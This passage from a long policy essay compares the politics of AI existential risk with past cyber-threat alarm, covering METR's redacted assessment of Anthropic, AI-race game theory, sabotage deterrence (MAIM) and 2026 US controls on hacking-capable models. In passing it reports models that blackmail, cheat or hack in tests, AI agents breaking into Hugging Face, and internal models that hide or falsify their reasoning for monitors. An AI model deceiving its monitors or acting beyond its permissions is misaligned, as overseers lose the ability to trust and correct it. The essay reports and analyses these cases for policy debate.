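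The public has not necessarily accepted the experts' alarm. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, also cited by Transformer, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group, behind job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The Quinnipiac and Seismic results are compatible, since people can be concerned about human survival when a pollster brings it up and still care more about finding work. The protest where Soares spoke drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

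The gap showed in an uglier way in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk from AI. People who work on that risk quickly condemned the attack, but many others cheered online, apparently because they dislike powerful executives.

Some campaigners want to close the gap by starting from what people already fear. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, thinks concerns about jobs, children and data centres will draw crowds that warnings of extinction never will. Cyber officials similarly cited credit card theft to make a national catastrophe believable. Leicht objects that a movement that campaigns on everything would eventually drop the risk that matters most.

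The cyber example gives Leicht some support. Updating a computer's software protects its owner's bank account and also makes the machine less useful to someone attacking the country, so it did no harm if people did so only to protect their money. But a law that protects children from chatbots might satisfy many worried parents without making more powerful models any easier to control. This is an inference, and McCoy has a fair answer, that Congress will act on AI anyway and will listen to whoever turns up.

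### Do the warnings serve the companies?

One reason to resist the alarm is that AI companies may profit from it. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies agreed to call for more research instead of fighting the science directly, and this became the standard defence of any industry with a harmful product. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found a new defence. Even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers, but AI companies talk about future catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and they suggest that only the makers of the technology can control it.

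Most of the evidence is about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which the industry saw as a threat to its profits. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules of American companies. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they followed a secret plan.

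The sequence also fits a more ordinary explanation. ChatGPT had just drawn wide attention to AI, so people who had worried about it for years suddenly had listeners. Companies also don't usually cite the fear of extinction when they argue against regulation. When the American government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, they mostly talked about China and national security. California's bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, relied heavily on the fear of catastrophe and would have made large AI companies test their models and accept legal liability. Although the governor vetoed it, the bill is evidence against the claim that the alarm was meant to keep regulators away.

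*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) offers stronger support for part of the charge. It examines 75 documents about safety from three companies that make chatbots, using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language creates and protects authority. The companies spread responsibility across themselves, their users and governments, but left it unclear who would be accountable if something went wrong. They described risk as vast and urgent, and proposed to manage it through constant monitoring, testing and gradual release, all of which they do themselves. They called for regulation selectively. De and colleagues conclude that this language makes the companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

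That finding about who gets to define safety is convincing, but a close reading of documents can't establish whether a company believes what it writes, let alone whether the danger is real. A company could be sincere about the risk and also hold the convenient belief that it is the right one to manage it.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. These remained from 233 items found in two large databases, after duplicates and papers that did not fit were removed. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found that the papers made many bold claims with little support and often described AI in human terms. One paper describes AI developing motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Few of the papers dealt with politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies.

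Those papers probably deserve the criticism. However, Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024 and included only peer-reviewed work, although they acknowledge that most of the field's debate happens elsewhere. Laboratories and testing institutes have since published most of the experiments in which models blackmail, cheat or hack. Bareis and colleagues also argue that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is true of human extinction, but testers can count how often a particular model cheats when it gets the chance.

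A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Businesses gained from the alarm about cyber threats, and some of the warnings still came true. Many of those who warn about AI also have no model to sell. Bareis and colleagues list Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known scientists, alongside entrepreneurs among the signers of the 2023 letters.

Critics of the companies can also have a stake. Igor Babuschkin, who signed the statement against Anthropic, co-founded xAI, a competitor. Thomas Wolf, another signer, co-founded Hugging Face, which had been in early talks with Anthropic about evaluating its models a month earlier, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Disqualifying people who have a stake would leave hardly anyone who knows the subject. A charge of self-interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that does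 not depend on the speaker's word.

### A danger that experts can partly test

The experts who warned about cyber threats had little evidence to show. They had no major cyber disaster to point to, so they used Pearl Harbor as an analogy. Secrecy made the lack of evidence worse. Hansen and Nissenbaum quote Nissenbaum's earlier observation that people who follow the debate learn "that much is withheld or simply not known", and that estimates of damage are either wildly inflated or too low. It was also hard to show what a cyber catastrophe would look like, whereas environmental campaigners had photographs of melting ice and dead forests. Even after the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia, the *Daily Mail* remarked that "in Estonia no one died".

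Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, either, and AI has had no founding disaster so far. But the break-in gives politicians firmer evidence than an analogy. Onwurah cited it in September when asking the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

The larger difference is that researchers can test for some of the danger before a model goes on sale. Cyber security had tests too. A bank can pay people to attack its network to learn whether they can get in, but this doesn't show whether any foreign government intends to try, which most of the argument was about. RAND's 1996 exercise could not show that either, because RAND wrote the enemy's part itself. With a misaligned model, much of the uncertainty is about how the system behaves, which a developer can measure by repeating a test.

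Such tests can't reproduce human extinction, and even good data on models cheating at tasks doesn't show that a model could endanger everybody. That claim still rests on argument. The tests may also become less reliable just as they start to matter more. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Outsiders can't check this, because the models are unreleased and the sources are anonymous. Evidence now exists that the board of 1991 could not point to, but the companies hold it.

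### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, unusual access to internal evidence: data on how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses, test scores for internal models, forecasts, and interviews with staff. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because AI that speeds up its own development could leave too little time to make each new model safe.

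Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide uncertainty range, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of the speed-up.

Readers can't see much of the evidence that persuaded METR. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could "accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published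 a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than the secrecy around cyber threats, where outsiders often didn't know what kind of evidence they were missing, but readers still have to trust METR.

METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. But it has been willing to criticize them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and faulted the sample size and framing of a survey that the report relied on. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is a reason to take its report of one seriously.

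METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which allows a rare comparison with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two times, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

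If Kayser-Bril were right that companies exaggerate future danger for gain, we would expect the public version to be more frightening, but it was slightly more reassuring. One small discrepancy in one report doesn't refute a theory about a whole industry, and Anthropic might have reasons to sound alarmed in an essay and calm in a risk report. But the discrepancy does suggest that people who worry only about exaggerated warnings may overlook understated risks.

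Politicians have begun to ask for the missing evidence. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked the company for the full METR report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the refusal strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition with one another ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

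Anthropic's reason for secrecy is better than it first sounds, because if AI is advancing too fast, publishing methods that speed it up would be irresponsible. The same secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more. But Byrne's second request largely avoids the problem. A committee of MPs does not train AI models, so giving it the report in confidence would not speed up anyone's AI development unless the report leaked.

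The MPs might still find the full report hard to use. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations are unsure how to combine it. A committee that received the full report would probably have to ask METR to interpret it.

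## Does state control of AI add to the danger it is meant to contain?

The fifth expectation was that a state can pay for defence without enlarging the hazard. It was the shakiest of the five even for cyber threats. For AI it may fail altogether, because a government that takes charge of AI to protect itself may end up making AI more dangerous. No single author sets out the argument in quite this form, but put together from several of them it has four steps:

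1. As AI systems become more capable, they matter more to national power.
2. Because they matter, governments want control over them.
3. A government with a rival uses that control to build more capable systems faster.
4. The hazard comes from systems that gain capability faster than researchers learn to align them, that is, to make them do what people intend.

Capable AI almost certainly matters to national power. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, and expects economic power to depend on how many AI chips a country has. The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic shows that governments want control, even when they stop short of ownership. The last step is also well supported. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that developers can work faster if they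 ignore safety. A race leaves less time for alignment research and draws money and people away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks.

The third step is the most open to doubt, because a government can use its control of AI either to run a crash programme or to forbid one. Some American officials want a crash programme. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

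Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower is consistently racing. They don't see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and China, at least in public, isn't acting as if it is determined to reach superintelligence first. In June 2026 the American government used its powers to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for a few weeks, which would not help the country build AI faster.

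AI companies also race without the state's involvement. METR estimated that the models of Anthropic, a private company with commercial rivals, were improving about twice as fast as before. Anyone arguing that state control adds to the danger therefore has to show that it makes the race worse than it would otherwise have been, not just that racing is dangerous.

### The software flaws that governments keep

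State control can also add to the danger in cyber defence. Patching a flaw in a hospital's software makes the hospital safer and gives nobody a weapon, but the agencies that defend a country's networks often break into other countries' networks too, and for that they need flaws that nobody has fixed.

When an American agency discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, officials can either tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it for spying or attack. They decide through the vulnerabilities equities process, in which officials from several departments weigh the competing interests, or "equities". They consider how many people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the same flaw, and how much intelligence it could yield. The process dates from around 2010, and the White House published its rules in November 2017.

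Earlier that year, the WannaCry attack had shown the harm that keeping a flaw secret can do. By most accounts, the National Security Agency (NSA) had found a weakness in the way Windows computers share files and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and in May somebody built it into WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in more than 150 countries, according to the Modern War Institute (2017), and British hospitals had to cancel appointments and operations. Many victims hadn't installed Microsoft's fix, but they'd had only two months to do so. They would have had much longer if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it first found it.

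The American Prospect describes the alternative as a "protect-first" strategy, under which a government strengthens the technology that everyone relies on. This makes it harder for that government to get into its rivals' systems or watch people at home, a trade-off governments have often been unwilling to accept. *Breaking the Cyber-Security Dilemma* (Dunn Cavelty, 2014) argues that a focus on the state and "its" security crowds out the security of individual citizens and makes the whole system less secure. The 2017 WannaCry attack fits that description very well.

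Even a government with purely defensive aims can make matters worse. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to feel safe make other states feel less safe, so that they respond in kind. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), the scholar Ben Buchanan describes how the United States hacked Chinese hackers in the 2000s to learn who they were and how they worked, so that it could defend itself better against them. The intrusion was useful to the Americans, but Chinese officials who discovered it would have had no easy way to know that it was defensive.

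Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, published the same year, builds a general argument on cases like this. As Lawfare summarizes it, a state has to get into other states' networks in advance both to be able to attack and to have the best possible defence. A state that finds an intruder in its networks is therefore likely to assume that the intruder is preparing an attack.

States made the cyber hazard worse in pursuit of an advantage, using security flaws that they could have helped to fix. It is therefore wrong to contrast harmless cyber defence with hazardous state control of AI.

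### Does AI differ in kind or only in degree?

The motives for state control of cyber flaws and of AI differ only in degree. An official who keeps a Windows flaw secret for spying and an official who wants a more capable model than China's both accept some danger to everyone to gain an advantage over a rival. Both can also lose control of what they guard. The Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's hacking tools, and a thief who copied a model's weights would do roughly the same to an AI programme.

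But EternalBlue needed someone to leak it and someone else to use it before it could do damage. A model that its developers can't control poses a different kind of danger. It could do damage while still in their hands, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, and perfect secrecy would not prevent this.

A government can also remove the danger of a software flaw more easily than the danger of an AI model. The NSA could have removed most of the danger from its Windows flaw by telling Microsoft about it. If a government decides that a model is too dangerous, it can order the developer to delete it, but other developers will probably learn to train a similar one within months.

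Defence is also harder to separate from attack with AI than with software flaws. A flaw that everyone has patched is no use to a spy, so a government has to choose between fixing it and exploiting it. But if a government buys its defenders a model that is better at finding flaws, its hackers can use it too. If the model is more capable in general, its developers may also find it harder to control.

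Some spending on AI, such as guarding model weights, is still purely defensive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, proposes a whole defensive strategy. Under it, the United States would neither try to win the race to AGI nor restrict its pace, and would put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course the technology takes. But the strategy also calls for capabilities to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, and a rival may well find these as threatening as Chinese officials would have found the American hackers.

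### A worked example

Whether a state programme makes a country safer depends on how much it changes the risk that a rival gains dominance through AI and the risk that people lose control of AI altogether. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes for now that the two risks are independent and equally bad.

| | Rival dominance | Loss of control | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
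| Racing programme | 5% | 12% | 16.4% |
| Restraining programme | 11% | 2% | 12.8% |

With no programme, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so the chance of at least one is 14.5%. The racing programme leaves the country worse off than that, even though it halves the risk officials were worried about. The country does better with the restraining programme, although rival dominance becomes slightly more likely.

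The same multiplication gives the break-even point. If a programme brings the chance of rival dominance to *d* and the chance of losing control to *c*, it helps only when (1 − *d*)(1 − *c*) is more than 0.855. A racing programme that cuts *d* to 5% therefore helps as long as *c* stays below 10%, while a restraining programme that lets *d* rise to 11% has to get *c* below about 3.9%. Racing can therefore help, and it would have done so here if it had raised the risk of losing control from 5% to only 8%.

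But people don't regard the two disasters as equally bad. Suppose losing control is *k* times as bad as rival dominance, and count both losses if both happen. A programme is then better than doing nothing if the drop in the chance of rival dominance is more than *k* times the rise in the chance of losing control. The racing programme cuts the chance of rival dominance by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of losing control by 7, so it beats doing nothing only if *k* is below 5/7, or about 0.71. It beats the restraining programme only if *k* is below 0.6.

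Two officials could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still want opposite policies. One who thinks Chinese dominance would be twice as bad as losing control of AI (*k* = 0.5) should race. One who thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as Chinese dominance should restrain. If Chinese dominance counts as 100 units of harm, the second official expects 125 units from the racing programme, 60 from doing nothing and 31 from restraint.

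Both views have precedents. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials in an AI race could come to accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of it. It contrasts them with the physicist Arthur Compton, who had to consider whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere and put the acceptable risk at three in a million.

The assumption of independence is even less realistic. The racing programme cuts the risk of rival dominance to 5% only if the rival carries on as before. If China responded by speeding up too, and that risk returned to 10%, the United States would face a 20.8% chance of loss of control or Chinese dominance. Racing would have added danger without reducing the risk of Chinese dominance. The 20.8% figure is optimistic, because two hurried programmes are presumably more likely to lose control of a system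 than one.

### Threatening to sabotage the rival

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is mainly about how a rival responds. It supports treating AI as a matter of national security but opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly fear what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next generation. One example would be 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if they made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Nobody could safely rehearse the later stages. The three think that people who start such a process at full speed will very probably lose control of it.

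They don't believe that China would wait to see how the project turned out. Satellites could easily spot a giant computing centre in the American desert, and many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would face an AI that nobody controlled if the project failed and would be at America's mercy if it succeeded, so it would have good reason to interfere first.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to deter one another with the threat of sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that tries to seize a monopoly on superintelligence must expect others to spy on its project and then sabotage it. Rivals could have insiders tamper with the training data, attack the cooling and power systems through the network or, as a last resort, fire missiles. A government could bury its computers to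 protect them, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff already exists, and that governments need only recognize it and keep it stable. They suggest that states agree on what each level of sabotage means, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would work. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a programme. Missiles might be, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that looks harmless. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. However, Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack. If one side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, the other might risk nuclear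 war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. This is bad for deterrence, because the threat would be weakest early on, when it could prevent a race, and strongest when carrying it out would be most dangerous.

MAIM also brings back the problem of EternalBlue. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls on states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects, and observes that an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. An agency that saved such a flaw for use against a Chinese laboratory would leave millions of other Slack and iPhone users exposed, as the NSA did with Windows users. The plan also puts laboratories in an awkward position, since they must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models but not secure enough to keep out a rival state. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, but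 Stuxnet spread beyond its target and Iran responded with cyberattacks of its own.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat the same fact, that a rival might attack an American project, as a reason not to begin one. They grant the two main assumptions of those who advocate racing, which are Aschenbrenner's belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and the belief that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions make a race far too dangerous to run.

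Futerman objected to Aschenbrenner that an American lead in AI would give China a reason to strike first, perhaps with a limited attack on data centres. Only three things could prevent this. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The Americans might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. China might also try to steal the research. If it succeeded, the American lead would disappear, and if it failed, it would have more reason to attack.

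The same assumptions also imply a greater risk of losing control. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army in the world would be catastrophic. For one country to gain a decisive advantage, AI would also have to improve very suddenly, because other countries would keep up with gradual progress. Such sudden improvement would leave researchers no time to adapt their methods of control.

A successful race for such a system might well end the democracy it was meant to save, because the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese. The worked example leaves out this risk, which would count against the racing programme.

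Katzke and Futerman accept that a rational state may race anyway. In their example, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. It therefore builds superintelligence. This is their answer to Sears, who thought that states contradict their own interest in survival when they tolerate threats to humanity.

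Katzke and Futerman don't think states are stuck in a race, because the 20% figure for China can change. They argue that AI is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The remedy for a trust dilemma is for each side to verify that the other is holding back. The checks need not be perfect. Mutual restraint is so much better than racing that a state should accept some risk of being cheated.

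*Superintelligence Strategy* is much more pessimistic about such agreements. It argues that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Yet its case against a Manhattan Project relies on satellites being able to see the site. If a rival can locate a project well enough to bomb it, it can probably also report the project as a treaty violation.

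Drawing on arms control research, *The Manhattan Trap* says that treaties work best for technologies that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian ones and that a country's army and economy don't yet depend on. It concedes that AI in general fails on both counts, but expects a superintelligence project to stand out. This expectation is the paper's weak point. By 2026 it looks less likely to hold, because the companies that build the most capable models also sell them to ordinary customers and to the Pentagon, and use them for their own research. An inspector could easily find the data centre and still be unsure what it was being used for.

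### How bad must the danger look before states hold back?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to work out how much leaders must fear losing control before restraint becomes rational, a question Katzke and Futerman don't answer. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both sides, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. The result depends on how large *C* is, how far ahead one side is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

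When two evenly matched states compete in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty, the formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds for *C*. Below about 1.6, both states race. Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Between these values, the states face the trust dilemma, where both will pause if they trust each other and race if they don't. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A government that wants its rival to hold back therefore has an interest in making defeat less frightening, which is close to the opposite of promising "dominance".

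When one side is ahead, the model allows a more awkward result, in which the leader pauses and the other side races to overtake it. An American official who opposes restraint will say that this describes the current situation.

The model favors restraint because it assumes that a state that pauses and then wins faces no risk of catastrophe. It also treats the contest as a single move between two players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, uses a different set of games and reaches a similar conclusion, finding that shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

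Roussel and colleagues are less persuasive when they argue that governments are coming to see *C* as higher. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and it includes the founding of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had dropped "safety" from its name more than a year before they wrote. Two of them also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This is a reason to examine their optimism more carefully, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

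### Can control slow AI down?

The four-step argument fails at the third step if governments use their control to slow development. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, wants them to do so. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

The best recent evidence on what a delay achieves comes from Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. The company had already put off pretraining its next model, the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision, according to a passage quoted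 in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic did not stop its research, so it presumably kept finding improvements that it can use in January. The estimate is rough, and the group wants a much longer slowdown, which gives it a reason to find this one inadequate. Still, Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks may be a real sacrifice for a company with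 competitors close behind and make almost no difference to when the world has to deal with dangerous AI.

The six weeks could still reduce the danger if Anthropic used them well. That would depend on the quality of the alignment work, which the forecast of when dangerous capabilities arrive doesn't measure. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that the company has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which may matter more than the date.

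Other kinds of delay look more effective. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are generous, since they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. If it continued this throughout, Lifland would expect delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

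A government, unlike a single company, can hold back every company in the country at once, so that none loses customers by being careful. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block training runs and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees but expects many disputed decisions. This strong form of state control would reduce the danger, so state control doesn't inherently add to it.

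A pause, however, again raises the problem of a rival. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to reach a deal with China, because he thinks alignment needs many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States start again and go as slowly as it could without losing, so even someone who wants a pause now would then let China's speed set the pace. The third step is doubtful as a description of what governments are doing today, but more plausible as a prediction of what they would do if negotiations broke down.

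### Is alignment research the equivalent of a patch?

A defender of the fifth expectation might say that governments should pay for alignment research because it makes AI safer without giving anyone a weapon. Amodei goes further and thinks well-built AI will be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

Amodei's argument depends on having a very capable AI, preferably before careless developers do, whereas patching software doesn't require anyone to build a more dangerous computer first. A government that accepted his argument would have a reason to build AI faster. Amodei acknowledges a version of this problem at Anthropic, where leading the field makes it easier to influence other companies but also speeds the field up.

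Alignment research is much closer to a software patch, especially if the researchers publish it. An American method for keeping models under control also makes Chinese models safer, which benefits Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed where treaties fail, because it would improve the chances that whoever first deploys a superintelligence knows how to align it. In their view, both countries would gain without either having to fall behind.

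Alignment has two drawbacks that a software patch mostly lacks. An AI that reliably does what its owner wants is more useful to everyone, including armies and dictators, so success in alignment could make governments want more AI sooner. It may also lead people to relax too early. Rendall and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, which governments trust because it hasn't failed yet.

Alignment research is still worth funding, but these are reasons to combine it with limits on speed. A more immediate worry is that security agencies might keep the results secret. The NSA knew how to make Windows safer but didn't share that knowledge because it was useful. An agency that discovered why a rival's models were unreliable would be tempted to do the same, and there is no obvious equivalent of the vulnerabilities equities process for deciding when to tell the rival.

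## What happened when governments handled AI as a cyber threat?

AI and cyber threats started out as separate problems, so people could use the history of one to predict the politics of the other. The two problems overlapped in 2026, when AI models became so good at hacking that the American government started to control who could use them. It did this largely with the agencies, laws and habits it already had for cyber threats. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director led much of the work.

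### From a new name to a ban

Britain moved first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, though little else changed at first. Alarm about a particular model did not prompt the change. The government listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime as the institute's priorities, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

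Fourteen months later, an AI model did frighten people in Washington. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Breaking into a system through a software flaw requires finding the flaw and then writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get in. Anthropic said Mythos could do both, and by June it said the model had found thousands of flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

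*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence. It finds that the model's improvement in exploiting flaws was real, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Other developers would probably have something similar before the end of the year, so a seven-month lead is a decent reason to give defenders the model first but a poor reason to restrict it permanently.

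The Trump administration had until then dismissed most proposals for testing AI. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes two meetings that the National Cyber Director's office held with companies and trade groups in late April, and a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Trump was due to sign an executive order in May at a ceremony with technology executives. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and others in the industry. In public, they mostly objected that the order would slow American companies in the race with China. Some also worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

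Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It gave the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

A week later Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It was available for three days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules that stop sensitive technology from reaching foreign buyers, to direct the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic then switched off both models for all customers, presumably because it could not tell which were foreign.

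The department withdrew the controls at the end of June, after weeks of negotiation, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up in the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

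By then OpenAI had already been affected. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. The company added that it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

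### How the American review works

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is ordinary cyber policy. Agencies must defend their networks better, and officials must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute the fixes.

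Section 3 of the order sets out the review of AI models, which applies to "covered frontier models". A model is covered if its hacking ability passes a certain threshold, which officials measure with a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the agency that protects civilian networks. The order has no other criterion, so a model's size, its knowledge of biology and its tendency to disobey instructions do not count.

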